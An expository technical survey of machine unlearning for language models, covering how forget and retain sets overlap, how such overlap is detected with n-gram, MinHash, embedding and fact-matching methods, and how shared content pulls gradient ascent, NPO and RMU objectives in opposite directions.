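# Overlap and Leakage Between Forget and Retain Data in Machine Unlearning

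## Forget sets, retain sets and the ways they overlap

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. For language models, this usually requires a forget set of text that specifies what to remove and a retain set that specifies what to keep. The two sets are separate by definition, but in real text collections their content often overlaps because the web contains many copies and paraphrases of the same material. For example, an article may be in one set while the other contains a reprint of it or a page that gives the same facts in different words. A method that uses both sets then trains the model to both forget and retain the same content.

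Demand for unlearning came first from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine-learning researchers came to read that right as also covering models trained on the data, a reading that remains disputed. Copyright supplied another motive, since authors have sued AI developers for training on their work, and unlearning looks like a way to remove a book or a news archive from a finished model. More recently, researchers have also tried to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. Developers already train models to refuse such questions, but users find ways around refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the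 knowledge is safer even when a user gets around its refusals.

### The common objective

Most methods continue training the model on both sets at once. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) gives the general form, in which training minimises

forget loss (on the forget set) + λ × retain loss (on the retain set)

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model predicts the text well. The forget loss is low when the model no longer reproduces the target. The number λ sets the weight of preservation relative to removal.

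Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and gradient ascent lowers it. Write L(S, θ) for the average negative log-probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the tokens in a set S. The combined objective is then to minimise

−L(forget set, θ) + λ · L(retain set, θ)

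*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retain weight λ is typically set to 1 and that the forget term still tends to dominate the updates. Other methods change what the two terms measure. Li and colleagues work on the model's internal activations, pushing them towards those of a novice on hazardous text and keeping them where they were on harmless text. Their retain weight was 5,000 for one model and 7 for another, so the weight has no natural scale and each team has to search for a suitable value.

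The retain term is needed because gradient ascent alone damages far more than its target. In experiments with invented author biographies, Maini, Feng and colleagues (*TOFU*, 2024) found that methods with access to a retain set did better than methods without one, although some models trained with a retain set still produced gibberish after two passes over the forget set. To save computation, they drew one random retain example for every forget example. This procedure does not compare the two texts. If the same sentence is in both sets, the forget term lowers its probability while the retain term raises it.

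In principle, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, but almost nobody can use all of it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) cites limits of storage, privacy and access, and instead uses an approximate retain set made of texts close in subject to the forget set plus general text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Researchers also have to assemble the forget set. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) describes searching a large corpus for passages of a requested work and cutting the matches into short windows, capped at 128 per work so that a single much-repeated source cannot fill the set. Because both sets are built by searching, any passage the search misses stays where it was.

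### The retrained reference model

Unlearning usually counts as successful if the unlearned model behaves like a reference model trained from scratch without the forget set. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) requires the two models to score about the same on any text and any measure. Maini and colleagues use a statistical test. For each question about the forget set, they compute how much probability a model assigns to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one, then test whether the distribution of this ratio differs detectably between the two models.

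Training such a reference model is usually impractical for a large language model, so benchmarks differ in where they put the target knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) distinguishes two designs. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on a small known corpus and then unlearn part of it, so training the reference only requires repeating the fine-tuning. WMDP targets knowledge the model learned in pretraining, so training a reference would require repeating the pretraining on data that outside researchers often cannot see.

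*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that the reference model on TOFU correctly answered a considerable portion of the forget questions, including some that were hard to guess, without having trained on them. The paper attributes this to the retained biographies, which resemble the forgotten ones closely enough for the model to infer answers. A correct answer after unlearning is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that unlearning failed.

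### Shared texts and shared knowledge

*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2026) gives an example in which a newspaper asks to have an article removed that states that a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday. An encyclopedia entry in the retain set records that a strong tremor shook the Japanese capital at the start of the week. The two sentences share almost no words, but a reader of either one learns that Tokyo had an earthquake.

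Overlap can take three forms here. The newspaper's article is a *shared document* if the retain set also contains it word for word, perhaps because a web crawler saved the page twice. If the retain set has a version from another site, with a new headline and the last paragraph cut, that is a *near-duplicate*, a text that differs only in small edits, formatting or excerpting. The encyclopedia entry contains a *restated fact*, which both sets express in different words. *Shared knowledge* covers all the facts that a model can learn from either set, regardless of wording.

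Forget and retain sets that share documents or near-duplicates overlap in both text and knowledge, while sets that only restate the same facts overlap in knowledge alone. A dataset builder can therefore ensure that no file is in both sets without ensuring that the sets share no facts. Jeung and colleagues write K_f for the knowledge in the forget set and K_r for the knowledge in the retain set. They observe that earlier work often assumes K_f and K_r do not overlap, but the two usually do when the text comes from many sources.

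Even the one-sentence example from Jeung and colleagues mixes shared and unshared knowledge. The encyclopedia supports the earthquake, the city and the approximate day, but only the newspaper gives the magnitude of 6.2. A reference model trained on the encyclopedia would learn about the earthquake but not its magnitude. Because a single sentence can contain both kinds of knowledge, sorting whole documents can't separate them. To control which knowledge is shared, Jeung and colleagues wrote their own corpus, which describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each in a different style. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and the other 60 appear in one document each.

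### Where the overlap comes from

Forget and retain sets most often overlap because they are drawn from the same source. For the News half of MUSE, Lee and colleagues took BBC articles published after August 2023 and divided them at random. No article appears in both sets, but a newsroom publishes many articles about a running story, and a random split spreads them across the sets. In WMDP, the biology papers in both sets come from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and the cybersecurity passages in both come from the code-hosting site GitHub. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports single-word overlap scores of 20.8% for the biology pair and 27.5% for the cybersecurity pair.

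Overlap can also be part of the design. The Books half of MUSE puts the Harry Potter novels in the forget set and articles from the Harry Potter fan wiki in the retain set, on the reasoning that a model should lose the books and keep general knowledge of the domain. But a fan wiki largely restates what happens in the novels. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, found that about a third of the facts they extracted from each MUSE forget set also appeared in the matching retain set. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that its method cut the average retain score on the News half of MUSE from 0.569 to 0.380, which the paper attributes to names, phrasing and themes common to both sets.

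Li and colleagues collected subject-specific retain sets for biology and cybersecurity, but switched to the general-purpose WikiText. They had found that their method worked better when the retain text clearly differed in content from the forget text, since the model would otherwise relearn what it had just lost. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on college biology questions barely changed (65.3% to 64.6%), but accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below random guessing. WikiText provides little information about where harmless virology ends and hazardous virology begins.

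Maini and colleagues saw the same pattern of damage. When they removed a twentieth of their invented authors, answers about the remaining invented authors deteriorated sharply, those about real authors less so, and those about world facts hardly at all. They concluded that text close in meaning to the forget set is probably the best retain text. But the retain text that best protects neighbouring knowledge is also the most likely to contain the target, so a useful retain set will have some overlap with the forget set even if it is collected carefully.

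Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue in *BLUR* that existing benchmarks use forget and retain sets so dissimilar that unlearning looks easier than it is. The two complaints sound opposed but are compatible, because the benchmarks they rework do not include MUSE, and WMDP as commonly run pairs hazardous biology with general-knowledge questions. They add that some content does not belong cleanly to either side. For example, whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines is an ordinary medical question, but it is also about botulinum toxin, which can serve as a weapon.

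### Removing influence or removing a capability

What should become of a shared fact depends on what the unlearning is for, and the literature pursues two aims under one name.

If the aim is to remove a document's influence, the unlearned model should match a reference model retrained without the newspaper's article. The reference model was still trained on the encyclopedia, so it retains the fact that Tokyo had an earthquake, and the unlearned model should retain it too. Jeung and colleagues derive this from the standard definition of unlearning. On their account, a method succeeds if it removes the newspaper's wording but keeps the fact of the earthquake, and erasing that fact counts as damage. This fits copyright law reasonably well, since, as Bogen and colleagues point out, copyright in the United States protects a work's expression but not its facts.

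Now suppose the shared fact is a step in making a pathogen more dangerous, and the aim is to remove the capability. It does not matter whether the model learned the step from the forget set or from a general biology paper. If the model still knows the step because the retain set supports it, unlearning has failed, even though the same outcome was correct in the earthquake example.

Bogen and colleagues draw a related distinction between *removal*, which takes discrete pieces of data out of training, and *suppression*, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. Removing documents cannot achieve suppression, they argue, because models generalise from the data that remains. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those images include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Similarly, a high-school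 chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and nobody wants a model that lacks that chemistry. The capability aim is mostly a form of suppression, even though its proponents speak of removing knowledge.

The influence aim has a problem when the retain set contains a full copy of the newspaper's article. The reference model was trained on that copy, so the definition, taken literally, leaves nothing to unlearn, though the newspaper surely intended otherwise. Such a copy is *leakage*, meaning content meant for removal that remains unnoticed in the retain set or in other data the model continues to learn from. Under this aim, the test for any overlap is therefore whether the second text is an independent source, like the encyclopedia, or a copy that the search for the forget set missed. Near-duplicates usually look like missed copies. An encyclopedia entry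 based on the newspaper's own report is harder to classify, and the definition of the reference model doesn't resolve the question.

TOFU has the clearest goal of the three main benchmarks. The goal is to remove the forget set's influence so that no test can distinguish the model from one trained on the retain set alone. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors. They assign 1%, 5% or 10% of these authors to the forget set and the rest to the retain set, so all the facts about any one author are in the same set.

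MUSE splits news articles at random into forget and retain sets, and it pairs novels to forget with a fan wiki to retain. It has the same goal of matching the retrained model, but one of its six criteria requires the unlearned model to be unable to answer questions about the forget set. These requirements conflict when the wiki also answers a question about the novels, because a model retrained without the novels could still learn the answer from the wiki.

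In WMDP, unlearning means removing a capability. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology forget set consists of the papers used to generate the biology questions. The matching retain set is a sample of general biology papers that leaves out the forget-set papers and any flagged by hazardous keywords. Both cybersecurity sets come from keyword searches of GitHub, using offensive techniques for the forget set and general computing topics for the retain set. Li and colleagues say they want to unlearn a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge from limited samples, so the forget set contains only examples of what should be removed.

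The WMDP forget corpus also covers only part of the knowledge to be removed. *SHRED* (2026) searched the corpus for the longer keywords in each correct answer. At least one appeared for 92.9% of biology answers but only 46.1% of cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences of vocabulary. A model retrained without those documents could probably still answer many of the questions, so matching a retrained model is too weak a standard for unlearning on WMDP.

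## Detecting overlap: shared text, near-duplicates and restated facts

Most tools for finding overlap between a forget set and a retain set come from earlier work on removing duplicates from the web text that language models train on. Training on every copy of a web page wastes computation and makes a model reproduce more of the text word for word. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) released two tools, one for finding passages that repeat exactly and one for finding near-duplicate documents. Several developers have since adopted these tools or similar ones.

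Earlier filters were cruder. The one used for RealNews, a collection of 31 million news articles, computed a hash (a short number that is the same for identical text) of each article's first 100 characters and dropped any article whose hash matched an earlier one, so a copy with a new headline could get through. Lee and colleagues found that 13.6% of the articles in the finished collection still had a near-duplicate in it, often because several sites had carried the same story.

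### Exact substring matching

The most literal method treats all the text as one long sequence of tokens and returns every passage above a chosen length that occurs more than once. Comparing each passage with every other would take far too long on a large corpus, so Lee and colleagues used a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the sequence, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For example, the suffixes of "banana" in order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The two suffixes that begin with the repeated string "ana" are next to each other. Repeated passages in a corpus end up side by side in the same way, so a single pass down the list finds them.

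Lee and colleagues searched for runs of at least 50 tokens that occur more than once. These runs made up 7.2% of the tokens in C4, a large web crawl, and 19.4% of those in RealNews. The same method can find text shared between two sets that are supposed to be separate. For example, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in the training part of C4 and 61 times in the part held back for testing. To check a forget set against a retain set, one can join the two, search for repeated runs, and keep those that occur in both.

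A match of this kind is strong evidence of copying or a common source, since people rarely write the same 50 tokens independently. However, the method misses any shared run shorter than 50 tokens. In a 100-token passage, changing two words, each about a third of the way in from one end, leaves no run long enough to match. In a benchmark of single news sentences, 90% of the entries were under 50 tokens, so the tool could not have flagged them even if they were identical. A forget set made of short question-answer pairs has the same problem. Lowering the threshold helps, but it also produces more matches on stock phrases and boilerplate.

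### N-gram overlap and Jaccard similarity

Counting n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) gives a graded score where substring matching gives a yes or no. The input is two texts, cut into their n-grams. One common output is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other. Another is the Jaccard similarity, which treats the two texts as sets A and B of distinct n-grams and divides what they share by everything they contain:

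J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0, for no n-gram in common, to 1, for identical sets.

Suppose the forget text is the newspaper's sentence from the earthquake example, "A magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday," and the retain set contains "A magnitude 6.2 earthquake hit Tokyo on Monday." Each sentence has eight words and therefore seven two-word runs. All but the two runs containing the verb appear in both sentences, so the overlap is 5 out of 7, or 71%. Together the sentences contain nine distinct runs, so the Jaccard similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. The table adds the encyclopedia's paraphrase and a sentence about a different earthquake.

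| Retain sentence | Same event? | Single-word overlap | Two-word overlap | Jaccard, two-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A magnitude 6.2 earthquake hit Tokyo on Monday | Yes | 7/8 (88%) | 5/7 (71%) | 0.56 |
| A magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Lima on Friday | No | 6/8 (75%) | 4/7 (57%) | 0.40 |
| A strong tremor shook the Japanese capital at the start of the week | Yes | 1/13 (8%) | 0/12 (0%) | 0 |

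The paraphrase shares only the word "a" with the newspaper. No threshold can sort these three sentences correctly, because the report from Lima scores far above the restated fact. N-gram scores measure shared wording, which usually comes with shared content when the texts are long and one derives from the other. They are of little use for detecting separate accounts of the same fact.

The choice of n also matters a good deal. With runs of five words, even the first sentence in the table scores zero, because every five-word run in an eight-word sentence includes the changed verb. In a 500-word article, the same change breaks at most five of 496 runs, and the Jaccard similarity stays at about 0.98. Developers who search training data for leaked test questions have not agreed on a value of n. OpenAI looked for 13-word runs for GPT-3 and 50-character strings for GPT-4, while Meta used runs of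 eight tokens for Llama 3. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found that models still completed some passages word for word after n-gram filtering had removed them from the training data, and they doubt that any single value of n will work.

### The n-gram analysis of WMDP

The best-known n-gram figures for an unlearning benchmark are those for WMDP in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. When the researchers replaced WikiText with WMDP's own biology and cybersecurity retain sets, their method barely worked at most layers of the model. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions mostly stayed within a point or two of its original 63.7%. It fell to near chance at two layers, but general-knowledge accuracy also fell there, from 58.1% to about 30%. The researchers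 suspected that the forget and retain sets shared text because both came from the same sources, so they counted the n-grams the sets had in common.

For a retain document x of k tokens and a set F of forget documents, the score is

score(x) = (1 / |F|) · Σ over f in F of [ (1 / (k − n + 1)) · Σ over i of 1(the n-gram of x at position i occurs in f) ]

The inner part computes the share of the retain document's k − n + 1 n-grams that occur somewhere in one forget document. The outer part averages that share over all the forget documents. The researchers drew 1,000 random documents from each dataset and averaged again over the retain documents. This gave the single-word scores mentioned earlier, 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. For two-word runs, the scores were 5.5% and 12.3%. The researchers call this a high degree of overlap and say it makes unlearning harder.

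The numbers are not enough to support that reading. The six most common words of English (the, of, and, to, a, in) make up about a fifth of ordinary prose, so two documents on unrelated subjects can reach 20% without sharing a fact. Subject vocabulary adds to the overlap. A PubMed paper on harmless gut bacteria and one on a dangerous virus both use words like "cells", "protein" and "infection". Counting two-word runs filters out some of this overlap but still includes "of the" and "in the". The higher two-word figure for cybersecurity may reflect set phrases in code and documentation more than shared techniques. The appendix also gives no baseline, such as the score of the biology forget set against WikiText, so it is hard to say whether 20.8% is high.

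Averaging also hides real copies. Suppose one retain document is a word-for-word copy of one of the 1,000 forget documents. That pair overlaps 100%, but after division by 1,000 it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the document's score and almost nothing to the average for the whole set, so these figures would not reveal a leaked paper. The highest match for each retain document would reveal it, and would have been more useful to publish. The researchers may still be right about why unlearning failed. The two sets may well share a lot of knowledge, but the n-gram counts are weak evidence for it.

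### MinHash and near-duplicate documents

Computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair is impractical for millions of documents. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, estimates it from short signatures. A hash function assigns a random-looking number to each n-gram, and MinHash keeps the smallest number for each document. Every distinct n-gram in two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that both documents have the same minimum equals the share of those n-grams that appear in both, which is the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate, and variants that need less computation keep several small values from one function.

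Lee and colleagues used five-token runs and signatures of 9,000 values, which one can think of as 450 groups of 20. A pair of documents becomes a candidate if all 20 values agree in at least one group. For a pair with Jaccard similarity s, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

Under this formula, the probability that a pair becomes a candidate rises steeply with similarity. It is more than 99% at a similarity of 0.8, about 30% at 0.7, and about 1 in 2,300 at 0.5. For each candidate pair, Lee and colleagues then counted the token edits needed to turn one document into the other, divided that number by the length of the longer document, and accepted the pair if the result was below 0.2. They linked accepted pairs into clusters. Most clusters in C4 were single pairs, but one had 250,933 members.

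This method finds pages that differ in a few names or dates, which exact matching can miss. Much of what Lee and colleagues found was machine-written text, such as flight advertisements with only the cities and months changed. These pages are awkward for unlearning because the words that change may be the only facts on the page, so two near-duplicates can contain different information.

MinHash can miss a short excerpt quoted in a longer document. If a 1,000-word retain article quotes a 100-word paragraph from the forget set in full, the two texts share 96 five-word runs out of 996, and their Jaccard similarity is below 0.1. Substring matching would find the quotation. Still, the two methods often agreed in C4, where 77% of the documents that MinHash marked for removal also contained an exact 50-token match.

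### Near-duplicates that survive deduplication

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much the remaining near-duplicates matter. They generated 100-token passages with a language model, made altered versions of each, inserted the passages and their variants into public-domain books, and continued training several small models on the books. They then tested how reliably a model's outputs revealed which original passages it had trained on, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the variants. A variant with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. A variant with half its tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19.

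They also searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from which duplicate documents had already been removed, by scanning 5% of it and scaling up the counts. For passages that still occurred about 1,000 times word for word, they estimated some 4,000 further variants within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing every variant that shared a 50-token run with the original would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits. They picked these passages because they were heavily repeated, so a typical sentence will have far fewer variants, but over 700,000 passages had at least 1,000 copies. They conclude that unlearning methods have to act on whole groups of related texts, and that a forget set listing only one member of a group is incomplete.

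Paraphrases had less effect. When Shilov and colleagues had three language models reword the passages, a paraphrase counted for 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and the figure rose with the number of four-token runs that the paraphrase kept. The test measured how well the model memorized a particular string of tokens, not whether it could answer questions about the content, so the result doesn't show that restated facts are harmless. A model could learn from an encyclopedia that Tokyo had an earthquake without getting any better at reciting a newspaper report of it.

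### Embedding similarity

To detect restated facts, a method has to compare meaning. The usual approach runs each text through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as overlapping.

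*RapidUn* (2025) applies this to unlearning data. For each retain item r, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any forget item f,

s(r) = max over f of cos(e(r), e(f))

where e(·) is the embedding, and then averages s(r) over the retain set. In one test the average ranged from 0.20 to 0.75 between sets that had no item in common, so a check for identical items would have found no difference between the extremes. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution in the WMDP score, at least for the individual document. The final average can still bury a handful of leaked texts in a large retain set, and a list of the closest pairs is more useful for finding them.

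Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, use embeddings to find retain text close to the target. Their forget questions cover the main claims of scientific papers. For each paper, they write retain questions from the cited work with the most similar embedding and add background questions from the paper itself. They report making sure that the forget and retain sets do not overlap. But the most similar cited work is a likely place to find part of the claim in other words, and separate forget and retain questions can depend on the same fact.

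The best evidence on how far a similarity threshold can be trusted comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, which studies leaked test questions rather than unlearning. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and searched it for reworded benchmark problems. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. Among the closest 0.1% of matches to programming problems, the share of true duplicates was near zero at the lowest similarity scores and 60 to 85% above 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.8, 15 to 40% of the flagged matches would therefore be false positives, and any duplicates below the cutoff would be missed.

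For that reason they had a language model read the candidate pairs. Against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand, it recognised at least 96% of the equivalent ones and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the others. It did worse when one problem contained the other but was not equivalent to it, missing 30.4% of such pairs in one benchmark and 16.5% in the other. These misses matter more for unlearning than the high accuracy on equivalent pairs, because forget and retain data usually overlap only partially. For example, an encyclopedia entry might cover three of the ten facts in a newspaper article.

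The same study compared the literal methods on the confirmed duplicates, and no single method found more than 6.5% of them. For problems from the competition site CodeForces, 13-word matching found 6.1%, a MinHash filter found 0.09%, and all the methods together found 10.9%. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the combined figure was 0.57%. These figures somewhat understate how well literal methods work in general, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data for literal matches, leaving mostly pairs that such filters miss, and because the same program can be written in many ways. Duplicates among news reports or biology papers probably share more wording. Even so, finding no n-gram matches between two sets is no reason to believe that they share no knowledge.

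Embeddings capture subject matter well but exact claims less well, so texts about the earthquakes in Tokyo and Lima would probably have very similar embeddings. When one vector represents a long document, a single sentence that restates a forget-set fact barely changes it. Splitting documents into short chunks reduces that problem but multiplies the number of comparisons.

The right threshold may also depend on the size of the corpus and on the model that will train on it. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) embedded about 190 million web documents from an already deduplicated corpus and measured each one's similarity to its nearest neighbour. Similarity rose slowly and predictably as samples grew to about a million documents, and much faster above ten million. A fixed threshold will therefore flag a larger share of documents as the retain set grows.

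Kazdan and colleagues also compared the gradients of 1,000 English texts with those of their translations into Chinese, French or German. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters, so a model learns much the same thing from two documents with similar gradients. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English texts, but in stronger models they were clearly more similar. By this measure, two texts can be separate for a small model and duplicates for a large one, so an overlap check tuned on the small model would be too lenient for the large one. This result is in slight tension with the finding of Shilov and colleagues that wording matters more than meaning, but their models had at most 2.7 billion parameters, and they noted that larger ones might behave differently.

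### Matching extracted facts

The most direct way to find shared knowledge is to extract facts from the forget and retain sets and compare them. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning*, did this for MUSE. They split the text into segments, resolved pronouns and other references, and used the REBEL model to extract facts as triples of two entities and a relation, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). They counted a forget-set triple as shared if the retain set contained the same triple or an equivalent one.

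For the News half of MUSE, they extracted 24,763 facts from the forget set and found that 7,851 of them (31.7%) were also in the retain set. For Books, 13,869 of 41,123 facts (33.7%) were in both. Unlike a similarity score, this method shows which facts the sets share. Their later paper *From Chaos to Clarity* bases its corrected unlearning scores on similar matching. An ideal extractor could separate shared from unshared facts within one sentence, such as the location and the magnitude in the earthquake example.

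Real extractors make mistakes. In a manual check, 76% of the extracted News facts and 61% of the Books facts were accurate, so a large part of the Books list is wrong before any matching begins. Jiang and colleagues call the matching itself an approximation, because identical triples can mean different things in different contexts. A triple saying that a minister visited Paris could match a report of another visit years later. Matching can also miss shared facts when the names differ. "Tokyo" and "the Japanese capital" are the same place, but a comparison of triples will miss this unless something maps both to one entity. The manual check didn't measure how many facts the extractor missed, so the true share of common facts in MUSE could be higher or lower than a third.

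Triples, which link two entities by a relation, are also better suited to recording who wrote a book or where an earthquake struck than to recording a laboratory procedure. A procedure depends on the order of its steps and the conditions for each, so two papers could describe the same one without producing a single matching triple. Matching triples therefore works better for the news and novels in MUSE than for the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, where a missed restatement would do the most harm.

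## How shared content sets forgetting against retention during training

A document in both the forget and retain sets contributes its loss to the combined objective twice, with opposite signs. If the two copies are identical, whether the model forgets or retains the document depends largely on the sizes of the sets and the weight λ. If the sets state the same fact in different words, the outcome also depends on how the model represents the two texts.

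### A document in both sets

Write ℓ(d) for the loss on document d, and |F| and |R| for the number of documents in the forget and retain sets. If all documents are equally long, each set's loss is the average over its documents. A forget document then contributes −ℓ(d)/|F| to the objective and a retain document contributes λℓ(d)/|R|. For a document in both sets, the two contributions add up to

(λ/|R| − 1/|F|) · ℓ(d)

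Training minimises the total, so a positive coefficient makes the model better at predicting d and a negative one makes it worse.

With 100 forget documents, 1,000 retain documents and λ = 1, a shared document has a coefficient of 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009, compared with −0.01 for a document in the forget set alone. Training therefore still raises the loss on the shared document, with 90% of the weight it gives a document in the forget set alone. Because ℓ(d) has no upper limit, a negative multiple of it has no minimum, so the copy in the retain set slows the forgetting slightly but doesn't stop it. Early stopping, or the harm that further steps would do to other retain documents, eventually limits the damage.

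The two terms balance at λ = |R|/|F|, which is 10 in this example. At λ = 20, the coefficient is +0.01 and training reinforces the document that someone asked to remove. Each copy counts separately, so with *a* copies in the forget set and *b* in the retain set, the coefficient is λ*b*/|R| − *a*/|F|. At λ = 1, ten reprints of a press release in the retain set would cancel one copy in the forget set. If the code sums the losses instead of averaging them, one copy in each set would cancel. Whether the model forgets a shared document can therefore depend on settings the developer chose for other reasons.

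Random sampling makes the retain copy matter even less in short runs. The procedure of Maini and colleagues draws one random retain example for every forget example, so a pass over the 100 forget documents has only about a one in ten chance of including the retain copy of d. After five passes, the chance that training has never used that copy is still roughly 60%. Most shared documents would then create no direct conflict, and the model would only be trained to forget them.

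### Losses that level off

Gradient ascent can wreck a model because its forget loss has no lower limit, so many developers use a bounded loss instead. The best known is negative preference optimization (NPO), which handles the forget text like an answer that a user has rejected. With a constant factor chosen so that it starts with the same force as gradient ascent, its loss for a document is

(2/β) · log(1 + exp(−β(ℓ(d) − ℓ₀(d))))

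Here ℓ₀(d) is the loss under the original model and β sets how soon the forget loss levels off. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, treat NPO as gradient ascent with a separate weight for each example. With the constant used here, that weight is

w = 2 / (1 + exp(β(ℓ(d) − ℓ₀(d))))

The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the model gets worse at predicting the document. For a shared document, the net coefficient becomes λ/|R| − w/|F|.

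In the example with 100 and 1,000 documents, this coefficient also starts at −0.009. The two terms cancel when w falls to 0.1. If the loss rises further, the coefficient becomes positive and training lowers the loss again. The shared document's loss therefore has an equilibrium, which it lacks under gradient ascent, where β(ℓ(d) − ℓ₀(d)) = ln 19, or about 2.94.

How much of the document the model still remembers at that point depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens. With β = 0.1, the value that Zhao and colleagues used for NPO, the loss has to rise by about 29. If both terms use sums, that is 0.06 per token for a 500-token document, which hardly changes the model's predictions. If both terms use averages, the rise is 29 per token. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.4 per token, so the model would have lost the text long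 before the two terms balanced.

A bounded loss also doesn't stop forgetting at the right point for shared content. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, weights each example by its current loss rather than by how much that loss has risen since the start, and the weight shrinks as the loss rises. When Zhao and colleagues had small networks forget one class of handwritten digits, a retrained model had a loss of about 4.4 on that class. At β = 2.5, the SimNPO weights fell to around 0.0001, which turned off the forget term and left the model close to the retrained one. For randomly chosen digits, the retrained model's loss was only 0.33, because it had learned the same shapes from the remaining images. An image with that loss still has a weight of about 0.3, so the forget term is still raising the loss at the point where it should stop. The same problem applies to shared text, which a retrained model also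 predicts well.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues released with WMDP, has a different effect on shared text. It works on the activations at one layer of the network. On forget text, it moves the activation h towards a target c·u, where u is a fixed random direction of length 1 and c is a chosen scale. On retain text, it holds h near its original value h₀. Both terms are squared distances, so for a text in both sets the relevant part of the objective is

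(1/|F|) · ‖h − c·u‖² + (λ/|R|) · ‖h − h₀‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h = (c·u + k·h₀) / (1 + k), where k = λ|F|/|R|

The best activation for shared text is therefore a weighted average of the random target and the original activation. The share of the target is 1/(1 + k). The table applies this formula to the settings of Li and colleagues. (The retain weights of 5,000 and 7 mentioned earlier belong to the first release of their method.)

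| Model | Retain weight λ | Scale c | Share of random target, sets of equal size | Share of random target, 100 forget and 1,000 retain documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1,200 | 6.5 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Yi-34B | 350 | 300 | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,600 | 300 | 0.06% | 0.6% |

The retain side far outweighs the forget side in every case. For Zephyr-7B, the retain set would need 1,200 times as many documents as the forget set before the activation moved halfway to the target. Still, even a small share of a long target can affect the model. With sets of equal size, the target adds a component of length 0.85 to the activation in Yi-34B and 0.005 in Zephyr-7B. How much 0.85 disturbs Yi-34B depends on the usual length of its activations at that layer.

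At the first step, the retain term has no effect because h still equals h₀ and the distance is zero. The forget term acts with full force, but as soon as the activation moves, the retain term grows, and it soon stops the movement. Gradient ascent starts with slightly less than full force on a shared document and never stops. With the same forget and retain sets, one method can therefore remove a shared document that the other keeps, and neither accounts for whether the document should be removed. Jeung and colleagues built DUSK to measure such differences.

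The derivation assumes that the activation on each text can be set independently, but every text passes through the same weights. Updates from the rest of the forget set therefore also disturb the shared text, and updates from the retain set protect forget text that merely resembles it. This protection may explain why the method barely worked at most layers when *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* used WMDP's own retain sets. According to the same paper, RMU makes a model give wrong or nonsensical answers because the random activations lower its confidence in every next token. If the activations stay near their original values, the model's confidence also stays near its original level.

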